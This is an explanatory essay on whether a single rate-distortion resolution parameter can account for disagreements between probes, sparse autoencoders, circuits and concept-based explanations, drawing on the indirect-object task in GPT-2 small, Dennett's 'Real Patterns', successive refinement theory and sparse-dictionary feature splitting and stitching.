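# Whether a single resolution parameter can explain disagreement between interpretability methods

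## Four kinds of explanation and how they come to conflict

Interpretability research tries to work out what information a trained neural network holds and how it turns an input into an output. Engineers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes the millions or billions of numbers that training produces, and those numbers come without labels. Researchers have developed several families of tools for interpreting these numbers, and four are widely used: probes, sparse dictionaries, circuits and concept-based explanations. When researchers apply more than one of them to the same network, the resulting explanations often conflict.

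One proposed reason that interpretability methods disagree is that every explanation they produce is a lossy summary, and the summaries differ only in how much detail they give up for brevity. A single resolution parameter would then explain the disagreements, and none of the explanations need be wrong. Judging this proposal requires some knowledge of what each method does and exactly what two methods disagree about.

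The methods conflict partly because they developed separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak of probing to 2016–2019, mostly among language researchers. The circuits programme came out of work on image networks around 2020, and sparse dictionaries reached models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024.

### Inside a small language model

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, which twelve layers update in turn. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a block of neurons, which each output a single number. After the last layer, the model computes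 a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The larger the gap between two tokens' logits, the more probable the higher-scoring token is relative to the other.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), which has become the field's standard test task. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap was 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1.

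### What each method takes in and gives back

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the technique. Training a probe requires activations from one layer and a label for each, and the probe succeeds if it predicts the labels of examples it has not seen. For the running sentence, a probe trained on activations at the final "to", with the names of indirect objects as labels, could return "Mary" with some degree of confidence. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) trained a probe on IOI sentences to predict whether GPT-2 small was about to get the answer wrong. Given one failure and one success, it ranked the failure as riskier about 93% of the time. Such a score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads, a limitation that *Mechanistic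 Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses.

Sparse dictionaries are learned without labels. Researchers collect a large number of activations and train a second, small network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set. Each entry in the set is called a latent, and it is inactive on most inputs. Researchers use dictionaries partly because single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that attention heads are polysemantic too. A good dictionary rebuilds activations accurately with few active latents. A stricter test puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and measures how much its performance drops. Sharkey and colleagues cite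 a drop of 10% in GPT-2 small's performance for dictionaries built from task-specific text, and 40% for dictionaries built from the full range of text.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on layer-9 activations at the end of IOI sentences. About 87 latents were active at a time, and they accounted for 99.8% of the variance. One of them, latent 622, was roughly nine times as active when Mary was the indirect object as when she was the subject. The dictionary therefore explains the running example as a sum of about 87 terms, one of which an interpreter would label "Mary is the indirect object". The dictionary is small and was trained only on IOI sentences, which probably makes such tidy latents easier to find.

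A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. To find one, researchers need the model, a set of sentences that share a task, and a measure of performance such as the logit gap. The main tool is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what depends on it. The choice of replacement affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results in practice, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice.

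Success for a circuit is faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the performance measure and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues used the plainer ratio of the circuit's logit gap to the model's, and their circuit of 26 heads reached 87%. Its account of the running sentence is a procedure. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads, among them head 9 of layer 9, copy the remaining name to the output.

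Concept-based explanations account for a model's output in terms of human-recognisable concepts, either named in advance or discovered. The best-known method for named concepts is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" output, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce in the model. The concept's vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. For each zebra picture, the user computes how the zebra score changes under a small step along v, which is the dot product of the score's gradient and v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this change is positive.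 Almost any set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues worked on images, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a later adaptation to sentiment in text. The application to Mary and John is hypothetical. One could collect sentences in which a name recurs, derive a vector for "repeated name", and count how often a step along it raises the logit of "Mary" in sentences whose answer is Mary. This would give one number for one concept. Collecting the sentences and deriving the vector amounts to building a probe, and Sharkey and colleagues class probes as concept-based. They distinguish methods that start from components and look for their roles from methods that start from a role and look for components that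 fill it.

### Units, causes and verdicts

Some explanations conflict because they use different units. Head 9 of layer 9 copies whatever name it attends to, whereas latent 622 concerns only Mary, and no agreed rule translates one into the other. Two dictionaries can also differ greatly in their units. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes supervised dictionaries for the IOI task whose entries stand for the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names. As few as three active entries approximated an activation well, compared with Munigety's 87. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) view such differences as compatible because the approaches describe the computation at different scales.

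The name latents may not be just a finer description of what head 9 in layer 9 does. If they were, one would expect the measured effects of the head and the latents to persist about equally well when the sentences are reworded. Munigety reworded the sentences ("After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed…") and measured both effects again. Copying the head's activation from a run with the right names into a run with other names closed 102% of the gap between the two runs before the rewording and 96% after it. Ablating a name latent caused a drop of 0.89 logits on sentences about that name before the rewording and 0.42 after it, although the latents were nearly as active as before.

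Other conflicts concern the cause of an output. For the output "Mary", the cause is the name movers in the circuit explanation and latent 622 in the dictionary explanation. Munigety ablated the fifteen most selective name latents together, found the model still right on 98% of sentences, and concluded that the network has redundant routes to the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each latent matters for only one name out of sixteen, so removing many of them takes away roughly one relevant latent per sentence. The figures fit this reading. If ten latents each cause a drop of 0.67 logits on a sixteenth of the sentences, the average should fall by 0.42, and the measured fall was 0.39.

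Moghadasi and Ghaderi give a sharper case. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences where the object given was "the keys", but on only 7.5% of the others. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the one most strongly correlated with failure had an automatic label about cryptographic keys. Ablating this latent reduced the number of right answers from three out of 45 to two, which does not support the explanation that the model confuses the keys with cryptographic ones and loses track of the names. Over five runs with fresh sentences, the failures on "the keys" persisted, but the top correlate varied among four different latents. The scoring also differed from that of Wang and colleagues, since the model had to produce the exact name as its next word, so a failure here need not mean that it gave "John" a higher probability than the correct name.

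The most basic conflict is over whether the model has a concept at all. Munigety's dictionary had latents for the sixteen names in its training sentences. When the sentence was about Anna, the most active latent was not one of the ten most selective, and it also served for Mark, Tim and Kate. The model still got every such sentence right. Judging by the list of latents, GPT-2 small does not represent "Anna is the indirect object", but a probe trained on sentences about Anna might well succeed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a similar case with higher stakes, in which dictionaries trained on general text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts have one.

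Hu and colleagues attribute many of these conflicts to the difference between information that a network represents and information that it uses. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in terms of causal inference. A probe measures whether a concept can be decoded, while an ablation measures what happens to the output when the concept is disturbed. A concept can therefore be decodable even if disturbing it doesn't change the output. This distinction can't explain every disagreement, because methods also give different results on the same test. Mueller and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, tracks the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions. They swapped the part of the activation that supposedly holds the position for its counterpart from another question, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.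 At the best layer, it did so 88% of the time for directions found with supervision, 80% for neurons and 70% for dictionary latents.

### The earlier dispute over feature attribution

Users of attribution methods, an older family, ran into the same problem. These methods score each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, for its contribution to an output. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes with the feature. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses its weights as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. For the running sentence, each method would give separate scores to "Mary", each "John" and every other word. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such scores describe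 how outputs respond to inputs, but not the internal mechanism.

Krishna and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work, and measured how often the methods disagree. They also argued that practitioners had little evidence to tell them which of the conflicting explanations, if any, to trust. In response, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* that networks be trained so that the methods agree. If training can produce agreement, then agreement is poor evidence that either method is right.

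*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) later gave an exact diagnosis, building on earlier work by Fumagalli and colleagues. It traces the disagreement to two sources, and an example with two features is enough to show each one.

The first source of conflict is interaction between inputs. Suppose a model computes 3·x₁·x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 3, but methods can correctly calculate different contributions for x₁. A method that fixes x₁ and averages over x₂ gives 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel. A method that measures how much the output drops when x₁ is removed gives 3. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two inputs and gives 1.5.

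The other source is the distribution of the features. Suppose the model computes x₃ + 2·x₄, where x₃ is again +1 or −1, x₄ scatters around x₃ with a standard deviation of 1, and in this case x₄ = 1. A method that fills in x₃ from its overall distribution, which averages zero, credits x₄ with 2. A method that fills in x₃ only from cases where x₄ = 1 credits x₄ with 2.76, because x₃ is +1 in about 88% of those cases and so averages 0.76. The disagreement is over whether x₄ should get credit for the information it gives about x₃.

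Herbinger and colleagues' remedy is to divide the inputs into regions. Where x₂ = 1, the first model is just 3·x₁, and all three methods give 3. A difference in resolution, or amount of detail, cannot have caused the original disagreement, because the rival explanations all gave one score per feature. Yet the remedy does add detail, since the user now needs a list of scores for each region. The count of two sources also depends partly on how disagreement is defined. Herbinger and colleagues exclude cases where one method explains a single prediction and another the model's overall behaviour, on the ground that these are different things to explain.

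The conflicts among probes, dictionaries, circuits and concept-based explanations might result from errors, like the story about encryption. The methods might measure different things, as the two scores for x₄ do. Or they might give different amounts of detail about the same thing. A resolution parameter could explain only this last kind of conflict. Which of these possibilities fits the documented disagreements?

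## The claim that one resolution parameter explains the conflicts

The strongest form of the claim that a single resolution parameter explains these conflicts requires every explanation to be about as accurate as any explanation of its length can be. A dictionary and a circuit would then differ only in how much detail they include, like a street plan and a road atlas. The atlas omits most streets, but this doesn't contradict the street plan.

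No single source states the claim in full. The mathematics comes from information theory, and the idea that none of the rivals need be wrong comes mostly from a 1991 philosophy paper. Some other parts come from work on AI explanations.

### The price of a bit

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with descriptions that may be somewhat wrong. The rate of a description is its length in bits, and its distortion is its average error. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, define the rate-distortion function as

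R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all descriptions X̂ of X whose average error is at most D.

Here I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the description X̂ carries about the source X. R(D) is the minimum number of bits needed per item when many items are encoded together. For normally distributed numbers with variance σ², under squared error, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit per item cuts the error to a quarter.

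The curve R(D) is the frontier. No description on it can become shorter without becoming less accurate. A user can pick a point on the frontier by minimising

distortion + λ × rate,

where λ is the resolution parameter, the amount of extra error that the user will accept to save one bit. A high λ gives a short, rough explanation and a low λ gives a long, accurate one. The claim is that different interpretability methods minimise this same quantity over the same candidate explanations, and differ only in λ. Nobody needs to have set λ on purpose. The penalty that keeps a dictionary sparse could do the job, as could the threshold below which a circuit-finding algorithm drops a connection.

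### Three bits and two targets

Suppose an activation is a single number, x = 16a + 4b + c, where a, b and c are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. An explanation includes some of these bits, and its reader fills in each missing bit with the average, ½. A missing bit with coefficient k adds k²/4 to the average squared error, which is 64 for a, 4 for b and 0.25 for c. Suppose also that the model's output is c.

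| Bits reported | Rate | Error on the activation | Error on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 68.25 | 0.25 |
| a | 1 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| b | 1 | 64.25 | 0.25 |
| c | 1 | 68 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a and c | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| b and c | 2 | 64 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Take the activation as the target first. Adding a to an empty explanation removes 64 units of error and costs λ, so it pays when λ is below 64. Adding b pays when λ is below 4, and adding c when λ is below 0.25. As λ falls, the best explanation grows from nothing to a, then to a and b, then to all three bits. A researcher with λ = 10 would report a, another with λ = 1 would report a and b, and neither would be wrong. (Shannon's function also allows noisy reports, such as a with an occasional mistake, so the true curve runs slightly below these points.)

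If the target is the output instead of the activation, reporting c removes all the error, while reporting a and b removes none. The best one-bit explanation is therefore c for the output but a for the activation. No value of λ makes c alone the best explanation of the activation, because c is included only when λ drops below 0.25, and a and b are already included by then.

Resolution and fidelity target are therefore separate choices. In the example, the network represents *a* but doesn't use it, so a probe would read *a* without error, and ablating *a* would leave the output unchanged.

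One could combine both targets into one objective by weighting the output's error by w and the activation's error by 1 − w. Then c is the better one-bit explanation when w exceeds 255/256. But w is a second parameter, and the claim is that a single parameter explains the conflicts.

The choice of inputs matters in the same way. If *a* is 1 in every test sentence, reporting it adds no information, and the best one-bit explanation of the activation becomes *b*. Munigety's dictionary, trained only on IOI sentences, therefore has a different frontier from one trained on general text, whatever λ each uses.

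A defender can limit the claim to conflicts between methods with the same target and the same inputs. This makes it more plausible but much narrower, because many methods have different targets. Dictionary training minimises error on activations, circuit researchers usually try to match outputs, and a probe has to match human labels.

### One network instead of many activations

Shannon's function concerns averages over a random source. That suits a dictionary, which researchers fit to a large sample of activations. A network, however, is a single object, and a circuit explains a mechanism inside that one object. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a version that needs no probabilities. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define it for a string of binary digits x as

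h_x(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(S), which is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S, takes the place of rate. The number of bits needed to pick out x from S, log₂|S|, takes the place of distortion, since a large set leaves much about x unspecified.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses strings with 0 in every odd position and random digits elsewhere. Suppose one such string has 1,000 digits. A very short program lists all 1,000-digit strings, but picking out the right one takes another 1,000 bits. A slightly longer program lists only the strings with 0 in every odd position, so picking out the right one takes another 500 bits. A program that lists just the one string needs no further bits, but it has to contain all 500 random digits. If these programs are 30, 50 and 550 bits long,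 minimising log₂|S| + λK(S) selects the second one for every λ between 1 and 25.

The middle program captures the pattern and none of the noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the simplest set of this kind the minimal sufficient statistic, and argue that it expresses all the meaningful information in x. More detailed sets only add noise. So some objects have a natural resolution, and an explanation of them can be too fine as well as too coarse.

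*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that the structure function, averaged over a random source, matches Shannon's curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004) found in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that single objects can depart greatly from this average. They had already proved, in their work on structure functions, that almost any downward-sloping shape occurs for some string.

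This causes a technical problem for λ. Suppose extra bits improve accuracy only a little over a long stretch, and then a few more improve it a lot. As λ falls, the explanation that minimises distortion + λ × rate jumps from the start of the stretch to its end. No λ selects the explanations in between, even though each is the best of its length. A defender can fix this by making the resolution parameter a cap on length instead of a weight on it, and the parameter is still one number.

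### A floor under explanation length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same mathematics to AI models. Rao defines an explanation of a model f as a function g that takes the same inputs and approximates the outputs, and measures its complexity by K(g). Let κ(δ) be the complexity of the simplest explanation whose average error is at most δ. The theorem is that

κ(δ) ≥ R_f(δ) − constant,

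where R_f(δ) is the smallest number of bits that can represent f to within an error of δ. A related theorem covers perfect explanations, which have to be as complex as the shortest program for the model itself.

This is only a lower bound. It rules out explanations that are too short for their accuracy, but it doesn't show that any method comes close to the bound, let alone that circuits and dictionaries lie on one curve. The proof takes only a few lines. An explanation with error at most δ is itself a representation of f with error at most δ, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such representation. For a single fixed model, this is nearly true by definition. The constant depends on the programming language and Rao gives no value for it, so the theorem may place no limit at all on short explanations.

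Rao's definition also fixes the fidelity target, because g has to match the model's outputs. If two researchers propose circuits that run through different attention heads but produce identical outputs, the definition treats them as the same function, so the theory can't represent the researchers' disagreement. A probe for the indirect object doesn't count as an explanation, because it predicts a label rather than the model's output.

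Another of Rao's results supports the earlier point about inputs. For a given complexity, the error of the best explanation around one input is, on average, no larger than the worst-case error of the best explanation for all inputs. Local methods such as LIME can therefore be both simple and accurate because they cover fewer inputs, not because they choose a better λ.

### Four tests

If two methods share a target and a set of inputs and differ only in λ, their explanations should behave in four ways that researchers can check.

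Lowering λ in the three-bit example keeps a and adds b. A finer explanation should likewise contain the coarser one, and the refinement test checks whether merging or dropping parts of the finer one recovers it. For example, merging all the latents for individual names should produce something that corresponds to a single latent in a coarser dictionary.

The equal-resolution test removes λ from the comparison. If two explanations have the same rate and the same distortion, resolution can't explain a difference between them, so they should agree. Ties are a partial exception. If an activation consists of two numbers, 16a and 16b, reporting either a or b takes one bit and leaves an error of 64. The two reports differ, but both are true, and a longer explanation could include both. Two explanations that give incompatible causes for one output disagree more seriously. Vereshchagin and Vitányi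 show that ties among the very best explanations are limited, since a string of length n has at most polynomially many best sets at each level of complexity. This is a small fraction of all possible sets, but it can be more than one.

The claim also assumes that rate and distortion each mean the same thing for every method. In practice, researchers measure rate by counting bits, active latents or retained edges. If these all stand in for one underlying quantity, an explanation that is simple by one measure should be simple by the others, and measures of fidelity should agree in the same way. The claim may fail this common-scale test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation), conciseness (its description length) and Kolmogorov complexity, and warn that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently.

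An explanation can use fewer latents and still take more bits to describe. Naming four latents from a dictionary of 24,576 takes about 54 bits, while naming five from a dictionary of 1,024 takes about 43, before counting the bits needed to record how active each one is. The four-latent explanation is therefore more parsimonious but less concise. Some researchers would add polysemanticity as a third quantity beside rate and distortion, and a research agenda that borrows renormalisation from physics casts doubt on the idea of a single scale.

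The frontier test checks whether each explanation is accurate enough for its length. In the three-bit example, reporting b and c takes two bits and leaves an error of 64 on the activation, whereas reporting a takes one bit and leaves an error of 4.25. The two-bit report is longer and much less accurate, so no λ justifies it, and it is a poor explanation at any resolution. The explanation that GPT-2 small confuses "the keys" with cryptographic keys is probably poor in the same way.

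In practice the frontier test can rule an explanation out but can't confirm that it is on the frontier. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a search can approach the structure function from above, by finding better and better sets, but no general procedure can compute it exactly. Finding a shorter and more accurate alternative proves that an explanation is off the frontier. If nobody has found one, the explanation may be on the frontier, or people may not have looked hard enough. It still makes sense to apply this test first, because a conflict with a bad explanation isn't evidence about resolution.

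### When good summaries don't nest

Information theory gives a partial reason not to reject the claim for failing the refinement test. Equitz and Cover studied descriptions sent in stages, with a rough version first and an addendum later. They call it successive refinement when the description is as accurate as possible for its length at both stages, which isn't always possible.

The paper's simplest illustration is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best one-bit description gives the number's sign and leaves a mean squared error of 0.36. The best two-bit description cuts the number line at 0 and about ±0.98, so it refines the one-bit description. The best three-bit description cuts at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. It has no cut at 0.98, so someone who knows only that the number lies between 0.50 and 1.05 can't tell which two-bit interval contains it. Merging three-bit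 intervals therefore can't produce the two-bit description, even though both descriptions are true and each is the best of its length.

For the bell curve, the problem disappears when the sender encodes long runs of numbers together, but it doesn't disappear for every source. Equitz and Cover proved that successive refinement is possible exactly when the best rough description X̂₁ and the best detailed description X̂₂ can form a Markov chain X → X̂₂ → X̂₁. This means X̂₁ depends on the source only through X̂₂, so anyone with the detailed description could produce the rough one without looking at the source.

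They also give a case in which no such chain exists. The source takes the values 1, 2 and 3, where 2 has a probability below about 0.17 and 1 and 3 are equally likely. The error is the distance between the true value and the reported one. At certain levels of distortion, the best detailed description uses only the values 1 and 3, while the best rough description also uses 2. With only two states, the detailed description doesn't contain the information needed to produce the rough one. *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) mentions another failure, for symmetric mixtures of bell curves under squared error. *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences* (2025) extends the theory to fixed sequences with no probabilities attached.

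So two explanations can fail the refinement test even though λ is the only difference between them. However, *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) cites a later proof that all sources are nearly successively refinable, which means that nested descriptions usually need few extra bits. That proof concerns the descriptions a sender could choose, so it doesn't guarantee that any two given descriptions will nest. Still, a difference in λ seems to account much better for a boundary that shifts from 0.98 to 1.05 than for two explanations with nothing in common. Failing the refinement test is stronger evidence against the single-parameter claim if the explanations also disagree at equal resolution.

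### Jones, Brown and the noisy bars

The idea that conflicting summaries can all be right goes back to a debate about the mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs really exist or are only a convenient way to predict what people will do. He answered that they are patterns, and that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a verbatim copy.

The main illustration is a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars, with some of the dots flipped at random. Copying it dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send the message "bars" with a list of the flipped dots. Even if a quarter of the dots are flipped, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits for the list, so the bars are a real pattern.

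Dennett then imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in such data. Jones relies on a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern with an error rate of perhaps 5%. Brown considers Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that the simple pattern takes less work, leaves time for more bets and makes just as much money. Dennett sees this as a practical trade-off between compactness and noise, in which either choice can be reasonable. Jones has a high λ and Brown has a low one.

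Even here, what the copy must preserve matters separately from its resolution. Someone who cares how noisy the picture is, but not which dots are wrong, could send "bars with 25% noise" and let the receiver flip a new random quarter of the dots. The copy would look right, but it would differ from the original in 37.5% of its dots, whereas clean bars would differ in only 25%. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* makes a similar point about Dennett's argument. Randomness is hard to compress if the aim is to reproduce a particular signal, but easy if the aim is to reproduce its statistics: "to model coin tossing, toss a coin".

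Dennett then describes a case that λ can't explain. Jones and Brown now interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both interpretations are compact and reliable in the long run, but they sometimes lead to different predictions. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. Each observer is right in some of these cases and dismisses the others as noise. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct. His argument doesn't require either interpretation to be more detailed than the other, so the two could fail the equal-resolution test and both still count as real. It therefore supports the conclusion that rival explanations need not be wrong, but not the claim that they differ only in resolution.

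A serious objection to applying this argument to neural networks resembles the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view, which Dennett discusses, that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies by comparing two programs that draw the bars. One prints sharp bars and then adds noise. The other scatters dots around five centres, then sharpens the picture by repeatedly making small groups of neighbouring dots take the majority colour. Someone who looks closely can tell the results apart, because the second program more often puts an edge one dot away from where it should be. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both pictures bars.

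That advice suits someone betting on dots, but interpretability researchers often want to know which program is running, and unlike Jones and Brown they can open the machine and interfere with its parts. If an explanation attributes an output to a head that plays no part in producing it, the explanation is wrong about the mechanism, however well it predicts. This objection applies most strongly to circuits, which are supposed to describe mechanisms, and less to a probe whose user only wants a warning that the model is about to fail.

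### Who holds which part

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that language models are lossy summaries of their training data. They use the information bottleneck, a relative of Shannon's objective, which minimises I(X; Z) − βI(Y; Z). Here X is the input, Z is the model's internal representation and Y is the output it should predict. The parameter β has the opposite effect to λ, so a higher β keeps more detail. During training, the representations of OLMo2 7B, an open language model, first gained information and then slowly compressed it, ending near the theoretical bound. This result concerns what a network keeps of its data, so it doesn't settle how two explanations of that network relate. Conklin and colleagues also describe much mechanistic interpretability as a search for lossless, one-to-one matches between input features and parts of a model, which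 is nearly the opposite of the claim.

Rao holds that explanations trade complexity against error, and cites work by Ganguly and Gupta that treats the choice of an explanation method as a rate-distortion problem. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the full claim. Hu and colleagues view the different approaches as compatible but don't reduce their scales to one number.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. They don't accept that rivals can generally be left to coexist. They point to two apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model, and want criteria for deciding which is better. One of their criteria, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is that an explanation should be hard to vary, which they define as a local maximum of

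log(accuracy) − complexity.

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. With its sign reversed, the criterion is distortion + λ × rate with λ fixed at 1, so an extra bit of explanation has to save at least one bit in describing the data. Because the criterion sets λ, an explanation that is best at another value can be worse.

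## Sparse dictionaries of different sizes

The single-parameter claim is most likely to hold for sparse dictionaries, because researchers choose their size. They can train one dictionary with 768 latents and another with 98,304 on the same activations, then check whether the larger one only adds detail. Any difference between the two can't come from their inputs or target, which are the same.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

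An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each latent. Each strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. The decoder stores a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x, for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.

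Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write this as

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec,

where f is the list of strengths and σ is the step that removes negative values. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f),

averaged over hundreds of millions of activations. (Some designs add a term that revives unused latents.) The first part is the squared error. The second penalises descriptions that use many latents, and a common choice for S is the sum of the strengths. The loss therefore has the same form as distortion + λ × rate. Other designs replace the penalty with a limit. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps k on average.

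The "size" of a sparse dictionary can mean its width, which is the number of latents it contains, or its L0, which is the average number active at once. If latents are like words, width is the size of the vocabulary and L0 is the length of a sentence. Having more specific words available can make a description shorter, more accurate or both.

Researchers who study width usually keep the sparsity settings fixed. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) does this to attribute any change to width. But fixing these settings doesn't fix L0. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty λ. Between the narrowest, with 768 latents, and the widest, with 98,304, L0 rose from 35.2 to 43.9 and the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. λ can't be the resolution parameter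 that explains these differences, because it didn't vary. A single parameter would have to be a measure of rate that combines width and L0.

### Feature splitting

The idea that larger dictionaries show the same features in finer detail comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic. They trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters in base64, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together they covered roughly what the single latent had. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

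They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries cover roughly the same range of features in less detail. This conjecture applies the single-parameter claim to one method. If it is right, a small dictionary summarises the model's features, and finding the correct number of latents matters less than one might expect.

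Some of the evidence fits a single resolution parameter well. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical text raised the probability of general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a wider dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The finer latents therefore reflected differences in the model's predictions as well as its input.

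Bricken and colleagues also linked latents that tend to be active together. The resulting pattern was "more complex than a tree", because latents in one dictionary both split and merged to form those in the next. If a small dictionary simply summarized a large one, the pattern would be a tree, with each fine latent belonging to one coarse latent.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues systematically compared dictionaries of different sizes using SAE stitching, a method that moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

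1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the latent in the smaller one whose direction is most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2 small, class the latent as new. Otherwise class it as a version of something the smaller dictionary already has.
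3. Add the new latents to the smaller dictionary one by one.
4. Link each remaining latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembles above the threshold. Then swap each linked group as a whole, so that the larger dictionary's latents replace the smaller one's.

The 0.7 threshold is based on reconstruction error. Adding a latent with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error, so it brought in information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding one above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the stitched dictionary contained the same information twice. By alternating steps 3 and 4, Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. They also moved from 16,384 latents to 32,768 between two dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B, but had to lower the threshold to 0.4. Distinguishing a new latent from a finer version of an old one is therefore partly a matter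 of judgement.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Between dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents fell below the similarity threshold, so differences between training runs probably don't account for most of the 43%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that one third of latents are new when the width doubles.

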